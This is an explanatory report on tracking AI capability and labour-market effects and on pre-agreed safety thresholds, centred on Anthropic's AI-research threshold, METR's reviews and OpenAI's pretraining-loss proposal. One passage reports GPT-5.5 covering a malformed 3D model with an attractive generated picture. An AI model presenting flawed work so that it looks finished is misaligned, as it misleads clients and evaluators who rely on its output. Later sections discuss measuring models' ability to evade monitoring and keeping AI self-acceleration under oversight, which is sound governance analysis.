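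Adoption also depends on cost. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount every time, each success would cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), far more than the median freelancer charged. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each success would cost about $363. These figures are upper limits on the AI's own cost, but they leave out the time someone spends finding the failures. A business might therefore ignore AI for years while its scores rise, then adopt it quickly once a success costs less than hiring a freelancer.

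Checking the work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that agreed with people on average about older AI models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model along with an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed the problem.

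Time horizons don't work well for these projects either. The AIs' success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer, so METR's doubling times for software tasks can't be used to predict when AI will be able to do other freelance work.

Other tests of professional work give very different scores. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scored 75.5% on tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take several hours. Hong found no model that met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. Scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks and the standard for passing, so the change over time on one test is more informative than a single score.

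*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks and seldom jumps on a few. If that continues, regular testing should reveal progress in an occupation before AI can do most of the occupation's work. But the warning could be short, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November.

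Demand for freelancers has changed in more complicated ways than the test scores might suggest. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for different kinds of work and offering larger budgets for AI-related projects.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms that employ 3.5 to 5 million people. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect. They found that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones.

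The 19% is the gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs. Since November 2022, employment of this age group had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is 19% below 1. Almost half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. If some graduates who would have become programmers took jobs there instead, they would widen the gap by both shrinking the first group and enlarging the second. Across all occupations at these firms, employment fell by only about 2% for this age group and grew for every older one.

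Several details point towards AI as a cause. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mostly from employers hiring fewer of them, rather than from more of them leaving, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The gap has widened since July 2025, when it was 15% on the same measure. An earlier version of the study gave 16% for September 2025, but calculated it differently.

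Other details make the cause less certain. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected AI as the most plausible explanation for the earlier results. Higher interest rates are one alternative, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain starting in 2022. That is very early for generative AI to be the cause, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022.

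Studies from France and Canada add to the difficulty. The Banque de France published its results in October 2026, and Head Topics reported Statistics Canada's results in November.

| Country | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Number of young workers in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap, with no sign of widespread job losses |
| France | Permanent hiring of young people in more and less exposed occupations since late 2022 | Larger fall in exposed occupations, but no discernible fall in total headcount |
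| Canada | Hiring in jobs with high and low exposure to AI | Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure, and no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring |

The French results are compatible with the American ones. Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people, of whom 100 are young, and each year employers hire 25 young people while 25 others leave or age out of the group. If employers hire only 20, the number of young workers falls by 5% in the first year, but total employment falls by 0.5%. A study of total headcount could easily miss this drop in hiring, which a study of hiring would find. French employers may also have replaced some permanent jobs with temporary ones.

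The Canadian results are harder to reconcile with an AI effect. If youth hiring also falls in jobs that AI can hardly affect, a weak economy is a more plausible explanation. AI could still have contributed in some occupations, and Canadian employers may have adopted it more slowly. Governments that each saw only one of these three studies could reach very different conclusions.

### Late signals and slow institutions

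Employers can respond only to abilities that AI already has, so employment data are a late warning of AGI. They may be late for labour policy too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap among young workers in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out, and economists still disagree about its cause. If a government had started building a retraining system that month and needed five years, it would finish in August 2030. In the economists' rapid scenario, labour force participation is down to 59.1% that year. A government that waited for total employment to fall would finish even later.

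The choice of data also affects the delay. So far, employers have adjusted the number of young people they employ but not their base pay, so a ministry watching only wages would have missed the change. Hiring usually changes before headcount, and tests of AI on paid work can show a change before either. But the earlier measures give more false alarms, because employers may never use an ability that AI has shown in a test.

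Economists worry that policymakers won't be ready if AI disrupts the job market, according to the New York Times journalist Ben Casselman (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Rising AI scores on paid work justify starting on the law and payment system for a new benefits programme, and testing retraining courses on small groups. These preparations cost far less than paying benefits to millions of people. Hiring and employment data can then guide how much the government spends and which occupations it helps. If the job losses never come, the payment system will still be useful in an ordinary recession.

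Tax reforms are harder to prepare because the right one depends on who receives the income from AI. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast was that the richest tenth of Americans would own 75% of the country's wealth in 2030. A government that relies on taxing wages should therefore also track workers' share of national income, which could fall even if employment held steady.

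## Thresholds agreed in advance

A government that waits until a milestone is reached to debate its response may lose months. A milestone becomes a threshold when the government decides beforehand how it will respond. Some AI companies set thresholds in their safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, these thresholds specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards.

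A usable threshold has five parts. The table illustrates them with a test that the Forum describes, in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. The table's other details are hypothetical.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | How much the model raises the novices' success rate |
| Level | A rise of 20 percentage points |
| Judge | An outside laboratory |
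| Action | The company withholds the model until its filters block such requests |
| Time the action needs | Three months to build and test the filters |

The company can dispute every result if nobody has named a judge to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. Without an estimate of how long it needs to respond, it may also find the danger three months before it can do anything about it.

Agreeing on a threshold early helps because a company has more reason to dispute it once its model has reached it, when acting costs money and rivals may be close behind. Early agreement also lets evaluators know which data to collect and gives everyone time to prepare the slow parts of the response. The disadvantage is that people have to choose the threshold when they know least about the danger.

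### Choosing the level

Suppose a government wants AI companies to pause and improve their security if AI has begun to speed up its own development dangerously. It thinks there is a 20% chance that this has happened, but it can measure the pace of progress only roughly. Its measurements average 2.2 times the old pace if the dangerous acceleration has begun and 1.4 times if it hasn't, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both cases.

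The table shows the expected loss for each trigger level, counting an unnecessary pause as a loss of 1 unit and a missed real danger as a loss of either 2 or 10 units.

| Trigger level | Chance of a false alarm if there is no danger | Chance of missing a real danger | Expected cost if a miss costs 2 | Expected cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 50% | 2% | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 1.6 | 31% | 7% | 0.27 | **0.38** |
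| 1.8 | 16% | 16% | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 2.0 | 7% | 31% | **0.18** | 0.67 |
| 2.2 | 2% | 50% | 0.22 | 1.02 |

The 0.38 is the sum of 0.8 × 0.309 × 1 for false alarms and 0.2 × 0.067 × 10 for misses. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the government should act once it thinks danger is more than 9% likely (1 ÷ 11). If a miss is only twice as bad, that threshold rises to 33% (1 ÷ 3). Two people who agree on all the evidence can therefore want very different thresholds if they disagree about how bad a miss would be.

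Better measurement helps more than fine-tuning the threshold. If a miss counts as a loss of 10, choosing a threshold of 1.8 instead of 1.6 adds about 0.06 to the expected loss. Halving the measurement error and adjusting the threshold to match would cut the expected loss from 0.38 to about 0.06.

The government also has to allow time to respond. Suppose the danger begins when progress is twice as fast as before, and the extra speed doubles every five months. If companies need five months to build safeguards, the government has to get them started when progress reaches 1.5 times the old pace. If confirming a measurement takes another five months, measurement has to begin when the true pace is only 1.25 times the old one. With errors as large as those in the example, that increase would be hard to tell from no change.

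### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It includes a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic applies this threshold only to AI research.

Under the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic's models can cross the threshold in two ways. One is to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

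1. Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. It compares this with both the rate it would expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen "in the absence of significant AI contributions". An extended rate covers at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
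3. If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The policy gives an example of what doubling means. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of that growth would happen in one year, and the combined effect would grow 81-fold.

Anthropic has revised this threshold four times since adding it in 2024.

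| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Split it into automating entry-level AI research and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| April 2026 | Defined the threshold more clearly |
| July 2026 | Ruled out a crossing when overall progress is steady or slowing |

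Anthropic (2026) made the April change after readers pointed out that the language could be clearer. The July change covers the case where AI helps a great deal but progress doesn't speed up, perhaps because good ideas are getting harder to find. Anthropic argues that these two effects could keep cancelling out, so the trend might continue. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

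### What crossing it requires

Anthropic doesn't have to stop training its models if they cross the threshold. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development work, systematic checks of how its models behave, and better internal attempts to defeat its safeguards. The industry recommendations are more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including the best-resourced states and its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

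Crossing the threshold can make outside review mandatory. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers models over the threshold and its redactions would stop readers from judging the risk for themselves, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions were reasonable. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

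Whether Anthropic has committed to delaying its work depends on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' efforts to reduce risk, and delay as needed until it does |
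| Neither of these applies | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

A close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards would fall into the last row. Many uncertain cases would too, because Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

### From "not yet" to "may imminently meet"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the updated threshold. The report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI.

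The models had also become better at the work of Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. That is progress toward the other way of crossing the threshold, which requires AI to replace the researchers completely.

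METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it reviewed the company's February report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, and had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

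In its 5 November review of the August report, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed what it calls the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible, since an early warning should come before the risk is high.

| Date | Source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
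| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its share sale | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR | The July models had plausibly crossed it |
| 6 November | Ajeya Cotra | Anthropic appears to have crossed it already |

Cotra quotes the filing, in which Anthropic calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". She bases her own reading on METR's assessment of Anthropic.

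### Why the judgments differ

Better data could settle some of the disagreement. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 was too wide to show whether Anthropic was above or below 2. Estimates also rose as newer models came out. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, then about 1.7 from the one for a Haiku model, and finally METR's estimate of 1.9, which included more unreleased models.

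Even with perfect data, people could still disagree about what the policy's wording means. METR compared recent progress with the overall trend from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires double the *fastest* extended rate. If progress over some three generations of models in that period was 20% faster than the trend, progress at 1.9 times the trend would be only about 1.6 times the fastest rate.

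It is also unclear how to count acceleration that AI didn't cause. If "in the absence of significant AI contributions" applies to both comparison rates, progress must be twice as fast as it would be *today* without AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would not be enough. If AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, as METR guesses, overall progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate, because without AI it would be about 1.3 times that rate. But if the first comparison is with the rate Anthropic would have forecast from past trends, the whole speed-up counts, as long as AI plausibly caused a substantial part of it.

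The phrase "observe or expect" causes a further problem because Anthropic meets that condition if it expects progress to double soon, even before it measures a doubling. "May imminently meet" avoids this problem because a company can think something is possible without expecting it. Anthropic wrote that wording for investors, who need to know what might happen, so it doesn't show that the people responsible for the policy had changed their minds.

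Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, also make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Brinsa reports that the officer, Sam McCandlish, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it didn't test the unreleased models itself, and its opinion has no formal effect on the decision about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

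The terms of outside reviews have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Still, a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish isn't fully independent.

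Anthropic can change the threshold too. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. The July revision may well describe the danger better than the earlier wording, but it also ruled out one way of crossing the threshold, and it did so a week before the date that the August report covers. Such revisions would be easier to trust if an outside judge had a say in them.

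### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another way to keep AI development from outpacing human oversight. His main measure was pretraining loss, which falls as a language model learns to give higher probabilities to the words that come next in a text. The logarithmic score for forecasters works in the same way.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic chief science officer Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal and gives the company's response. The table compares the proposal with Anthropic's threshold.

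| Part | Anthropic's threshold | Pachocki's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The rate of progress, and how much of it AI plausibly caused | Pretraining loss and other measurements |
| Level | Double both comparison rates | "Common limits" for all companies |
| Judge | Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Each company |
| Action | Outside review in some cases, and a delay in some competitive situations | Stay within the limit |
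| Time | 30 days for outside reviewers to comment | Until the company can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough |

Pachocki's proposal is much clearer about what action to take. Anthropic's measure is more directly related to the danger, because loss doesn't show whether AI is speeding up its own development. But companies can measure loss more directly, and Kaplan says it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

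But loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's article. The last column gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where higher scores mean more capable models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
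|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A company that agreed not to let its models' loss fall below 0.89 could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though o3 was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

oaoage gives two more of Kaplan's objections. Companies could move the number by changing how they train or test their models, and a limit on loss could push them toward more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the numbers fall but not the numbers themselves. A common limit would therefore need a shared test, or a separate number for each company.

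Kaplan prefers to combine measures of a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a partly different set for the public to follow: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

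Using several measures makes a threshold harder to game, but someone has to decide beforehand what happens when only some of them reach their levels. If the company must act only when all of them do, it can wait for the slowest one. If any one is enough, false alarms become more common. Three independent measures that each have a 10% chance of a false alarm have a 27% chance of producing at least one.

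### Automatic triggers and binding commitments

Sarma and colleagues are wary of tying policy to automatic triggers. No exam or benchmark result has dramatically changed policy so far. Experts also disagree about what the same data mean, so a rule that demands a fixed response will often depend on disputed evidence. They do recommend concrete triggers for *reassessing* plans, and they think comparing several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure.

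The Anthropic case supports part of this objection. If the law had required Anthropic to stop training at 2, a major decision could have depended on the small gap between 2 and METR's figure of 1.97. The company would also have had a strong reason to prefer whichever measure kept it below the threshold.

But the earlier milestones are weak evidence against thresholds, because no government had promised to act on them. Their inaction is a reason to agree on a response beforehand, although it doesn't prove that governments would keep to the agreement.

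An automatic response can also be modest. An outside review costs little compared with stopping development, so a company could commit to holding one even on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for a pause. Anthropic's policy says it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. A company could also commit in advance that, if the evidence is unclear, it won't expand its use of a model until the outside reviewers have finished.

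Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic used to have a rule to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. In February 2026, the company replaced this rule with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

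*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. The old versions also warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is more critical and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises or benefited from people who relied on them. Someone might have joined the company because of the old rule, or a lawmaker might have held off regulating it. If a company can drop a commitment when it becomes a burden, people should give its next one less weight.

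Anthropic argues that if one company stopped while less careful rivals continued, the world could become more dangerous. That is a good reason not to expect one company to bind itself alone, but it is also a reason for rules that bind every leading developer. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

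National rules may not be enough either. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry in September to improve its models more slowly. In a second essay on 30 November, he still opposed a full stop but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

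Amodei's promise to stop doesn't specify a measure, a level that would trigger the stop, or an outside judge. To make it binding, Anthropic would have to say what evidence would show that it couldn't build AI safely, and let someone outside the company decide whether that evidence had appeared.
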